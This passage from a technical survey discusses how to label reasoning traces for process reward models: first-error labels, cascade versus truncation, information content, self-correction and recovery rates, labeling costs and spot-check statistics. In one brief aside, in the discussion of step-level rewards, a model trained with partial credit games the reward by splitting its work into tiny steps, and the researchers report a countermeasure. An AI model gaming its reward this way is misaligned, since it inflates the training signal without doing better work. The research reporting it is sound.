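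Gan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that treating errors as permanent hurts performance. Their PRM tracks the probability that a trace currently contains an unresolved error, and it can lower that probability if a later step repairs the mistake. When they removed this ability, so that an error was permanent as in a cascade, the ProcessBench score fell by 1.3 points and accuracy in PRM-guided search fell by 3.3 points. This is only a hint, because they changed the model and not the labels.

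### How much information the position adds

A verdict on a trace of 16 sections has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. A first-error label has 17 possible values, one for each section and one for "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. A full set of labels has 2¹⁶ possible values, so it carries at most 16 bits.

Labels reach these maximums only if every value is equally likely. In practice some values are easier to guess than others, and a label that one could have guessed is less informative. If h is again the chance of an error in a section after a sound prefix, judging one such section yields an average of

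H(h) = −h log₂ h − (1 − h) log₂(1 − h) bits

The information in a first-error label is H(h) times the average number of sections the labeler reads. For h = 0.1, this is 0.469 × 8.1, or 3.8 bits. Full labels would carry 0.469 × 16, or 7.5 bits, if errors after the first occurred independently and at the same rate.

| Chance of an error per section (h) | Verdict | First-error position | Full labels |
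|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 bits | 3.5 bits | 11.6 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.7 bits | 3.8 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 0.05 | 1.0 bits | 3.2 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.9 bits | 2.0 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Upper bound | 1 bit | 4.1 bits | 16 bits |

Under these assumptions, a labeler who stops at the first error loses information in exact proportion to the reading skipped. At h = 0.1, the labeler skips 49% of the sections and loses 49% of the bits. For a strong model, with h at 0.02, both percentages are small.

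Real traces fit the assumptions only loosely. Sections that build on a mistake are predictably wrong, so full labels usually carry less information than the table shows. First errors may also cluster more than they would under a constant h, which makes their positions easier to guess.

A verdict on whether a trace is correct is least informative when almost every trace is flawed. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, so learning whether one of them does provides about 0.6 bits of information. Lightman and colleagues note that most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so another negative verdict adds little. If a project has already used an answer key to select flawed traces, as theirs mostly did, a verdict adds almost nothing, and nearly all the information is in the position of the first error.

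Bits measure how unpredictable a label is. Whether a reward model learns more from the extra bits is a matter for experiment.

### First-error labels against outcome labels

Lightman and colleagues designed a small-scale experiment to isolate the value of the position. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM, built on GPT-4, as the labeler. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a much smaller model and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

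- The large PRM's step labels up to the first error. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- A verdict from the large PRM, positive only if it accepted every step.
- A verdict from checking the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues then had each reward model choose among 500 solutions to each test problem. The models trained on first-error labels chose correct answers clearly more often than the others at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's verdicts worked better than training on answer checks, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to answer checking accepting solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

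The comparison between the first two kinds of label is especially useful because the same labeler supplied both, and they differ only in whether they locate the error. But it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because the ORMs learned to predict the verdict at every token, while the PRMs made one prediction per step. The labeler was also a model, and its judgments may be easier for a small model to imitate than a person's.

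In Lightman and colleagues' large-scale experiments, which used human labels, the PRM also outperformed the ORM. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%. These results are harder to interpret because the two models had different training data. The ORM had about ten times as much, but the PRM's consisted mostly of flawed solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly.

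Uesato and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit on grade-school problems. They trained an ORM on 96 solutions per problem, then trained a PRM on their 1,560 human-labeled solutions, starting from the ORM. Each reward model helped select among 96 new solutions. The ORM's selections had wrong final answers on 14.8% of problems and the PRM's on 14.1%. Among selections with correct answers, raters found faulty reasoning in 4.4% of the ORM's and 3.5% of the PRM's. These rates are averages across raters, who disagreed a lot. The ORM's rate is 0.6% if both raters have to find an error and 8.3% if one is enough. Because the PRM started from the ORM, these small differences measure the benefit of adding a few first-error labels to many outcome labels.

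Lightman and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible. In their data, too, a small amount of step labeling performed about as well as a large amount of outcome labeling, and step labeling did better when the amounts were similar.

Uesato and colleagues also found that their ORM, though trained on outcome labels, agreed with those labels on only 77% of steps and with the human prefix labels on 85%. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, but caution that this may be specific to such problems.

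### Learning the position from verdicts alone

Jia and colleagues built a training method on the possibility that a model can work out where errors are from verdicts. A trace is flawed if any of its prefixes is flawed, so they tried the obvious approach of comparing the verdict with the highest error probability that the PRM assigned to any prefix, but the PRM soon became an ORM. The last prefix is the entire trace, which is enough to predict the verdict, so the error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped.

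They replaced the maximum with a weighted average. If pₜ is the error probability for the prefix ending at step t, its weight is

wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) ÷ Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

and the prediction for the trace is the sum of all the wₜ × pₜ. A small α makes this close to the maximum, and a large α makes it close to a plain average. With α = 0.2 and error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the last two prefixes receive 98% of the weight and the prediction is 0.89. Every prefix keeps some weight, however, so the PRM can't ignore all but the last. Sound openings also appear in correct traces, where training pushes their error probabilities back down.

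Jia and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 PRM800K solutions, half of them flawed. They kept only the verdict from each human label, not the position, and trained a PRM that scored 64.3 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on the cascaded positions did about equally well. The 64.3 slightly overstates the method's performance because it is the best score from several values of α on ProcessBench itself. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law, chemistry and psychology, the verdict-only PRM scored 46.0 and the one trained with step labels scored 49.4.

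The verdicts in these results came from people who had already found the first error and could record its position with no extra work, even if the position seems almost worthless for training. Verdict-only training saves labor only if a machine supplies the verdicts, usually by checking final answers, and then the results are weaker. Jia and colleagues' method, trained on 445,000 solutions with answer-based verdicts, averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues' PRM, built on the same base model but trained on PRM800K's human labels, averaged 56.5. The training problems and solutions also differed, but Jia and colleagues agree that their method still trails PRMs trained on human step labels.

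One likely reason is that faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer. Jia and colleagues simulated this by replacing up to 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones that were still labeled correct, and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But on olympiad problems, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 32% to 52% of the solutions with correct answers, well above the 20% maximum in that test.

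### Stretching a small set of labels

A project with a few first-error labels can also let the PRM label more data for itself. Gan and colleagues trained one PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and another that added its own high-confidence predictions as extra labels, known as *pseudo-labels*. They compared the two in three tasks:

- In beam search, the PRM repeatedly chooses which partial solutions to continue. Pseudo-labels improved accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, often by five points or more.
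- In reinforcement learning, the PRM provides feedback while another model trains. Average accuracy was 61.8% with pseudo-labels and 59.0% without, but ordinary training on final answers gave 63.0%.
- In choosing among finished solutions, pseudo-labels reduced average accuracy from 69.1% to 66.1%, barely above the 64.4% from taking a single solution at random.

Gan and colleagues scored finished solutions by the last step, where a PRM trained on truncated labels has had the least supervision. That may explain part of the poor result. Pseudo-labels can also reinforce a PRM's mistakes as easily as its correct predictions.

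Real outcome labels were a better supplement to human step labels. Trained only on human step labels, Gan and colleagues' own design scored 58.3 on ProcessBench and chose correct finished solutions 72.0% of the time. The results were 56.2 and 74.2% with only outcome labels, and 65.8 and 74.4% with both. The outcome data came from a different, larger collection, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of label, but it suggests that step labels help more with finding errors than with choosing correct solutions.

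### The position as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards those with correct final answers. Every step in a wrong solution receives the same penalty, including the sound steps at the start.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the first-error position to avoid penalizing the correct steps before it. They examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, these correct steps made up 34% of the solution's steps. They located the errors automatically by scoring each step with an existing PRM and marking the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error.

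Their method gives half credit to the part of a wrong solution before its first error and none to the rest, then subtracts the group's average. Suppose that one solution in a group of four is correct and the other three each go wrong a third of the way through. The average credit is (1 + 3 × ½ × ⅓) ÷ 4, or 0.375. The correct solution receives +0.625, the parts before the first error +0.125, and everything from the error onward −0.375. If all four solutions were wrong, GRPO would give them the same reward and the model would learn nothing, but this method would still give more credit to the parts before the first error than to the parts after it.

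Across eight mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% for one model, from 36.6% to 38.0% for another, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for a third. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that converts the share of steps before the first error into a single reward for the whole solution. It did worse than GRPO on two of the three models and about as well on the other. The first error's position seems to help most when it is used to reward individual steps.

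Rewarding the entire opening taught the model to split its work into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the step with the error. Liu and colleagues countered this by withholding the reward from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement.

The method penalizes everything after the first error, so it is a form of cascade labeling. In the 20! solution, it would discourage ten correct factoring steps along with the mistake. Because a PRM located the errors, the gains don't show how much human first-error labels would add. Those labels could still train the PRM or check its accuracy.

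### Reusing the labels

Labels are often reused after the original project ends, but truncated data has limited uses beyond training. PRM800K's phase 2 solutions, for example, make poor test cases because they end at the first error. The 20! record keeps the text of all 16 steps in a separate field, so a benchmark designer could restore the missing steps and ask a grader to find the first error. But the restored steps would have no labels, so the benchmark could not test whether a grader recognizes sound work after a mistake or finds a second, unrelated error.

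Cascaded data carries a different risk because it can be mistaken for full labeling. In the 20! record, cascading labels 14 of the 16 steps as wrong, while a full reading finds three. Truncation keeps only three steps and labels one as wrong, so neither method gives the true share of wrong steps.

However, first-error labels from a random sample of traces can be used to estimate h. The estimate is the number of first errors divided by the number of steps that labelers judged, excluding steps that a cascade filled in. If labelers judged 900 steps in 100 random traces and found a first error in 60 of the traces, the estimate would be 60 ÷ 900, or about 0.067. The same labels estimate the share of traces with an error, here 60%, but not the average number of errors per trace, because labelers stopped at the first error.

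## What a first-error label misses when a model corrects itself

Researchers developed the first-error protocol for short solutions, in which one mistake usually invalidates everything after it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) records only the first logical error in each trace because later errors may depend on it. But a reasoning model often tries an approach, notices a mistake, goes back and finishes with a sound argument. A first-error label for that trace shows where the mistake occurred but not that the model corrected it.

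Training data is one likely reason newer models correct themselves more. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in datasets that developers use to refine models. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui also gave 14 models without reasoning training the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced that gap by 89.3%, so these models could often correct a mistake but rarely started to do so unprompted.

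In *ReasoningFlow*, an analysis of 1,260 traces, reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, and most of their wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. Language models did most of the labeling, so the counts are approximate. Still, the earliest wrong step in a long trace may well be one the model soon abandons.

### Propagation and cessation

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wrote two rules for labeling the steps after a mistake:

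- *Error propagation*: a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- *Error cessation*: a step is correct if it repairs the earlier mistake or introduces a new approach that is free of errors.

Their instructions add that the last step is correct only if it gives the right answer.

Suppose a cyclist rides 36 km at 12 km/h and then 30 km at 20 km/h, and a model must find the total riding time. The table compares the labels under these rules with the training targets from a first-error label.

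| Step | Model's text | Yang et al. | Cascade | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total is the time for the first stretch plus the time for the second. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The first stretch takes 36 ÷ 12 = 4 hours. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The second stretch takes 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 hours. | 1 or 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | The total is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 hours. | 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | Wait, 12 × 4 is 48, not 36, so the first stretch takes 3 hours. | 1 | 0 | none |
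| 6 | The total is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 hours. | 1 | 0 | none |

Step 4 adds correctly but gets a 0 because it uses the wrong time from step 2. A lenient step label would give it a 1. Steps 5 and 6 get a 1, although prefix labels would mark them 0 because the trace already contains an error. A 1 therefore means roughly that the model is reasoning from sound premises at that point.

Step 3 is correct and doesn't use the mistake, but it also doesn't repair it or start a new approach. The propagation rule, as stated in the paper, covers only steps that build on an error, so step 3 should pass. The prompt that Yang and colleagues gave their labeling model leaves out that condition, so step 3 would fail under it. The difference matters in long traces, which often contain work on separate parts of a problem. In the 20! solution from the previous section, ten correct factoring steps are in the same position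 as step 3. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a clearer rule, under which a later step with no new mistake is correct unless it relies on the earlier error as a premise. A project that adopts the propagation and cessation rules should add this one.

### How PRMs score corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. The solutions in one set had no errors, and those in the other had errors that the model later corrected. The figures are the share of each set that each PRM judged correct.

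| PRM | Error-free | Self-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

These drops don't necessarily reflect poor error detection, because the self-corrected solutions do contain errors. A PRM that predicted prefix labels perfectly would reject all of them and score zero. Rejecting them would be a serious fault in a PRM that chooses among finished solutions, but it is what someone looking for errors would want. Leniency may explain part of the Qwen PRM's high score of 88%, since about 37% of the steps it accepted in a separate test of individual steps were wrong.

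Yang and colleagues then trained their own PRM on 1.7 million samples labeled under the two rules. On the steps of 800 test solutions it reached an F1 of 0.828, against 0.758 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. This is the ordinary F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted steps that are correct) with recall (the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts). The two parts are more informative:

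| Training data | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| Labels under the two rules | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |

(The precision and recall for PRM800K actually give an F1 of 0.769, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

The PRM800K model was too lenient on reasoning that follows a mistake, although one might expect training on first-error labels to make a PRM too harsh. It accepted 96% of the correct steps but also many of the wrong ones. This fits how PRM800K was made. Most of its flawed solutions have no labels after the first error, so a PRM trained on them is rarely trained to recognize steps that build on a mistake. The Math-Shepherd row also shows that a PRM can reach 0.758 by accepting nearly every step.

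Post-error labels may not account for the whole gain. A language model supplied the training labels, and OpenAI's o1 helped label the test set under the same rules. People who reviewed o1's judgments accepted 96.3% of them, but they saw its explanations first, which may have swayed them. The test solutions also came from the same generator as the training solutions, and both were much longer than those in PRM800K. The new PRM therefore had the advantage of familiar writing and solution lengths as well as extra labels.

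Another experiment reduces the worry about familiar writing. Yang and colleagues had a different model write 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, then kept ten per problem, at most two of them correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 15 or 16 problems, depending on how they split the text into steps. The best of the other PRMs did so for 10 or 11. However, this test doesn't separate the effect of post-error labels from that of training on long traces.

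The fairest comparison uses the same kind of solutions and the same labeling model throughout. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on every label, a second on the same solutions truncated at the first error, and a third on enough additional truncated solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels. They then used each PRM to choose among 64 solutions per problem.

| Training labels | MATH problems solved | AIME problems solved |
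|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |
| Truncated, same solutions | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Truncated, same number of labels | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |

When both datasets contained the same solutions, the labels after the first error helped a little. When both had the same number of labels, that advantage disappeared on MATH, and the truncated data did slightly better with 16 or 32 candidates per problem. The advantage on the AIME was only two problems. In this experiment, a label after the first error helped about as much as a label from a new solution.

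For a project that pays labelers, whether to read past the first error depends on how much it costs to start a new trace. In the earlier example of 16-section traces with a 0.1 chance of error per section, a labeler who stops at the first error judges 8.1 sections per trace on average, so it takes about two traces to get as many labels as one fully labeled trace provides. The amount of reading is about the same, but the labeler may have to understand a second problem. Reading on is therefore better value when problems are hard to understand. If the project has several traces for each problem, starting another one adds little cost.

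Recovery is also a problem for automatic labels, because a rollout may correct a mistake in the prefix it is meant to test. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions by rollouts, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

### DeltaBench's section labels

He and colleagues avoided the problem in DeltaBench by having people judge every section, at about $15 per trace. Annotators recorded whether each section:

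- introduces a new strategy;
- contains reasoning that helps to reach the right answer;
- contains an error;
- contains a reflection, meaning that the model re-examines its own work, and whether that reflection is correct.

If a section has an error, the annotator marks only the first wrong step in it, so the first-error protocol in effect restarts with each section. Suppose the first four steps of the cyclist's problem formed one section and the last two another. The annotator would mark an error at step 2 in the first section and mark the second as correct. From these labels, a reader could tell that the model recovered, but not that step 3 was sound.

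The labels also show that about 67.8% of the reflections were useless and 27% of the reasoning was redundant. He and colleagues count a reflection as effective if it leads to the right answer, so the useless ones may include harmless checks of correct work and real corrections in traces that later failed for another reason. The traces came from models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may reflect more effectively.

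A labeler can't take the word "wait" as evidence that a correction will follow, because useless reflections can look like repairs. In one trace that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a model comparing runners' speeds divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625. It checks its work twice, confirms the wrong figure each time, and finds the correct answer, 1.6, only on the third attempt.

DeltaBench can also show how much a benchmark would lose by keeping only the first error. It scored seven models as critics in two ways, by how often they found the first error and by an F1 score over all the flawed sections.

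| Critic | First-error accuracy | F1 over all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Scoring on first errors and scoring on all errors rank the critics in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Only DeepSeek-R1 moves by more than one place, from fifth on first errors to third on all errors, and on both measures it is within two points of the two critics it overtakes. First-error labels would have been enough to rank these critics, but they might not be enough for critics of similar strength, and they can't be used to test whether a critic recognizes a successful repair.

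### Reasons to stop anyway

Correctness after an error is hard to define, even if the labeler can tell which steps depend on the mistake. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps of logic-puzzle solutions by whether the premise and the conclusion were each correct. They needed separate categories for a wrong conclusion from a correct premise, a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise, and a correct conclusion from a wrong premise by luck. The lucky steps made up less than 6% of the total, but labeling any of them "correct" or "incorrect" is misleading. When GPT-4o applied the same categories, it matched the human labels only 71% of the time.

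Another argument for stopping is that early mistakes often decide the outcome. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that text alone. If this answer was wrong, the final answer usually was too, and final accuracy was 40% lower than after a correct first step.

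A wrong first step in this sense differs from a first error. The opening may run to a thousand tokens or more, and it can count as wrong just because the model hasn't finished the problem. A problem's difficulty may also cause both a wrong opening and a wrong final answer, although the drop was still 33% on the easiest group of problems.

Liao and colleagues got more direct evidence by planting the mistakes. They took correct conclusions, changed the answer by 1 or 10, and gave the model the altered text as the start of its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the unaltered text to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. In another test, on 53 hard problems, most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points when they continued from a flawed opening instead of starting afresh. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best performer, lost no accuracy, so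 the harm from an early mistake evidently depends a great deal on the model.

### How often newer models recover

Several studies from 2026 report recovery rates, but they define recovery in different ways.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has first-error labels, mostly by physicists, for 237 physics traces. Of these, 83 ended in a wrong answer and 154 in the right one, but 24 of the 154 contained an error. If every wrong answer came from an error in the trace, then 107 traces were flawed, and 24 of them (22%) still reached the right answer. Some of those 24 traces' errors may not have affected the answer even if left uncorrected.

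*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) defines the recovery rate as accuracy on traces with at least one detected failure. For reasoning models, this rate was 23% on VisualPuzzles and about 46% on MathVista, two sets of problems with images. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step computation helps, but less often than ordinary models on the logic test LogiQA2.

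A correct answer doesn't prove that the model repaired its error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly after researchers insert an error into their reasoning. It also includes a test of whether the model has recovered from the error or is just ignoring its written reasoning.

A model is less likely to correct a wrong answer quickly if it has been giving that answer consistently. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) interrupted traces at intervals to ask for the current answer, then let the model write another 256 tokens. When a wrong answer matched all the recent ones, Qwen3 corrected it 10.3% of the time and a DeepSeek model 5.4%. When it matched fewer than half of them, the rates were 31.3% and 27.9%. The rates over a whole trace could be much higher, since these cover only the next 256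 tokens. For a labeler, a repeated wrong answer is a reasonable sign that the model won't correct it soon.

The most detailed records of recovery come from *agents*, models that carry out tasks by operating software. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 agent traces containing 1,403 errors and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%. The recovery rate was 54.8% in desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. In the desktop and browser tasks, it rose from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

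These rates may not carry over to written reasoning. An agent that types into the wrong box can see the result on the screen, but a model working through a proof has only its own text to check.

### Recording the error and its repair

Duan and colleagues record up to three positions for each error. The *onset* is the step where the error first occurs. *Recognition* is the first step that shows the agent has noticed it. *Recovery* is the first step at which the error no longer blocks progress, judged by a criterion written for that error. In one trace, an agent booking a flight selects the address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 (onset) and types "SEA" into it. It notices the problem at step 5 (recognition) and reopens the airline's page at step 8 (recovery).

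Recognition is optional because an agent can recover without showing that it noticed the error, as happened in 172 of the 725 recoveries. If the same error returns after a recovery, it counts as a new one. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every label.

The median recovery took two steps from the error's onset in the desktop and browser tasks and three in the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These figures cover only the errors that agents repaired, so they don't show how long a labeler should wait for a repair before giving up.

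Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some but not all, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A label that records the repair of the first error and ignores later ones could therefore make a trace look better than it is.

Another approach is to label the earliest error from which the model never recovers. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators do this for 170 unsuccessful agent runs, after marking every failure in each. An earlier benchmark had attributed the outcome of one run to a failure that the system got past by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-browsing one. The run actually failed because of a later error involving an invented file path. First-error labels would regularly misidentify the cause in this way, since 68% of the runs in one of the study's four groups had at least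 two failures.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), which labels the errors of coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable if no recovery was observed, even if one was possible. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a more demanding test, under which an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. A labeler can check the first definition by reading the trace, but the second requires a judgment about what would have happened had the error been corrected.

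### What the extra reading costs

Marking only unrepaired errors doesn't reduce the reading, because a labeler must read to the end of a trace to know that an error was never repaired. The labeler only avoids writing up the repaired errors. Barke and colleagues report average times of 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in total.

*CodeTracer* (2026) has annotators work backward from a failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision caused the problem. This can save reading if most of the trace is unrelated to the failure. But if the labeler has to read everything along the way, they read 11 sections to reach an error in section 6 of 16, compared with six if they start from the beginning.

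Recording only the onset and repair of the first error takes less work. In the 16-section example, suppose the model repairs half of its first errors, each in the next section. The labeler reads one extra section in those traces. When the first error is never repaired, the labeler looks for a repair until the end, which takes an average of 9.6 more sections. The average across all traces rises from 8.1 sections read to 12.5. It rises further as repairs become rarer, reaching 14.4 if the model repairs only 22% of its first errors.

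A labeler could avoid most of that extra reading by going at most two sections past the error and recording either the repair or "not repaired within two sections". Under the same assumptions, the labeler would read 9.3 sections. This limit would miss slow repairs, but it would catch most repairs if they come as quickly in reasoning traces as they do in agent traces.

If a script can check the final answers, a project can also use the results to choose which traces to read further. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) combines the position of the first mistake with the outcome of the task to separate runs that succeeded despite a mistake from runs that failed after one. Annotators could stop at the first error in every trace, then later finish reading only the flawed traces with correct answers. If these make up 22% of the flawed traces, as in the physics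 data, annotators would read an average of 9.9 sections.

| Design | Sections read, of 16 | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 8.1 | 49% |
| Read up to two sections past it | 9.3 | 42% |
| Stop, then finish flawed traces with correct answers | 9.9 | 38% |
| Read on until the first error is repaired | 12.5 | 22% |
| Mark only errors that are never repaired | 16 | 0% |
| Judge every section | 16 | 0% |

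The two-section limit looks best suited to training a PRM. It requires about 15% more reading than stopping at the first error, but it supplies examples of quick repairs and of steps that build on a mistake, which truncated data lacks. A benchmark that tests whether graders recognize repairs needs labels on every section, because a grader's judgment of a section can't be scored if annotators never read that section.

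The outcome check may be enough to estimate error rates without further reading. In the physics data, first-error labels alone would mark 107 of 237 traces (45%) as flawed, again assuming that every wrong answer came from an error in the trace. Adding the outcomes shows that 35% of the traces ended in a wrong answer and another 10% contained an error but ended correctly. Reading the 24 traces in the last group to the end would show how many contain a real repair and how many reached the right answer by luck.

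## Checking sampled passages instead of whole traces

All the designs so far start at the top of a trace, whereas a spot check can sample sections from anywhere in it. Checking four sections of a 16-section trace would cut the reading by 75%, provided the person can judge each one without reading the others.

### Picking the sections

The simplest rule is to pick sections at random, each with an equal chance. The share of picked sections that contain an error is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole collection, meaning it is right on average over many draws.

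A project can also use stratified sampling, which divides the sections into groups and picks some from each. Position is an obvious way to group them. DeltaBench reports that early sections mostly analyze the problem, reflection and checking become more common later, and conclusions increase toward the end. Picking one section from each quarter of a trace ensures that the sample includes all these kinds of work, but it makes the estimated error rate only slightly more precise. Suppose errors occur in 2% of sections in the first quarter and 12.7% of the rest, or 10% overall. Stratifying by position would then reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 2%.

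A project can also group sections by type. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the sentences of a trace into eight roles, such as planning, recalling facts, computing and self-checking. The model also marked sentences that make no checkable claim, which a spot check could skip. If computing sections make up a fifth of the collection but half of the sample, the project has to weight their error rate by one fifth in the overall estimate.

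Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested stratified sampling on translations that experts had already scored in full. They simulated an annotator who scores only 5% to 50% of the segments. Over many draws, sampling from every document in proportion to its length reduced the estimate's average error by 8% for English–German and 14% for Chinese–English compared with random sampling, because segments of the same document tend to get similar scores. Any single stratified sample was only slightly more likely to be more accurate than a random one.

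Finally, a project can have a model score every section and send the most suspicious ones to people to check. He et al. ranked the sections of each trace by a PRM's scores. With the best of six PRMs, the lowest-scoring section contained an error 49% of the time. Random picking would match that only if about half of all sections contained errors. With the worst PRM, the figure was 9%, and random picking would do better if two sections in 16 contained errors. These PRMs date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

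A sample of the passages that a scoring model rates most suspicious overstates the error rate and underrepresents errors that the model can't recognize. Most of the models that He and colleagues tested were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing strategy errors, so samples chosen with them would probably contain too few strategy errors.

### What a spot check can say about one trace

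Suppose m of a trace's n sections contain an error and a person checks k sections picked at random. There are C(n, k) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(n − m, k) of them miss every flawed section. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

For a trace of 16 sections, this gives:

| Flawed sections | Check 2 | Check 4 | Check 8 | Check 12 | Needed for 95% |
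|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 16 |
| 2 | 24% | 45% | 77% | 95% | 12 |
| 3 | 35% | 61% | 90% | 99% | 10 |
| 5 | 54% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 7 |

If only one of a trace's 16 sections is flawed, checking 15 of them finds it 94% of the time, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking all 16. A clean spot check is therefore weak evidence that the whole trace is correct. If each section independently has a 2% chance of an error, 72% of traces have no errors. After a person checks four sections and finds no errors, the chance that the trace has none rises only to 78%.

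Finding an error proves that the trace is flawed but doesn't show where it first went wrong. If three sections are flawed and the checker samples four sections, the sample has a 61% chance of including at least one flawed section but only a 25% chance of including the earliest one. About six in ten samples that contain an error therefore miss the first error, and the checker can't tell which samples those are.

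A spot check produces step labels for the sampled sections, and a developer can train a PRM on those while leaving the other sections out of the loss. It can't produce prefix labels for the sections before an error it finds, because nobody has judged everything up to that point. It also can't supply the answer key for a benchmark like ProcessBench.

Checking four consecutive sections makes the passage easier to follow, but it is a poor way to find errors that are close together. If three adjacent sections in the middle of the trace are flawed, a random run of four includes at least one of them 46% of the time, compared with 61% for four sections picked separately at random. Picking one section at random from each quarter of the trace finds an error 75% of the time if the three flawed sections are all in the same quarter, and 58% if they are in three different quarters.

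### One section from many traces

Spot checks are much better suited to estimating an error rate across a large collection. Suppose 10% of sections contain an error and a project can check 400 sections. It could check one section from each of 400 traces or all 16 sections of 25 traces.

With an error rate of p, a single section has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.09 here. Sampling one section from each of 400 independent traces gives a standard error of √(0.09 ÷ 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

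Sections of the same trace are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of flawed sections in a trace is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the trace's error rate:

[p(1 − p) ÷ n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor on the right the *design effect*. It is 1 when the sections are independent and n when they are perfectly correlated, in which case reading more than one section of a trace adds no information. For n = 16 and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 4. The 400 sections from 25 traces then give the same precision as 100 independent sections, and the standard error doubles to 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 16%, compared with 7% to 13% for the 400 separate traces.

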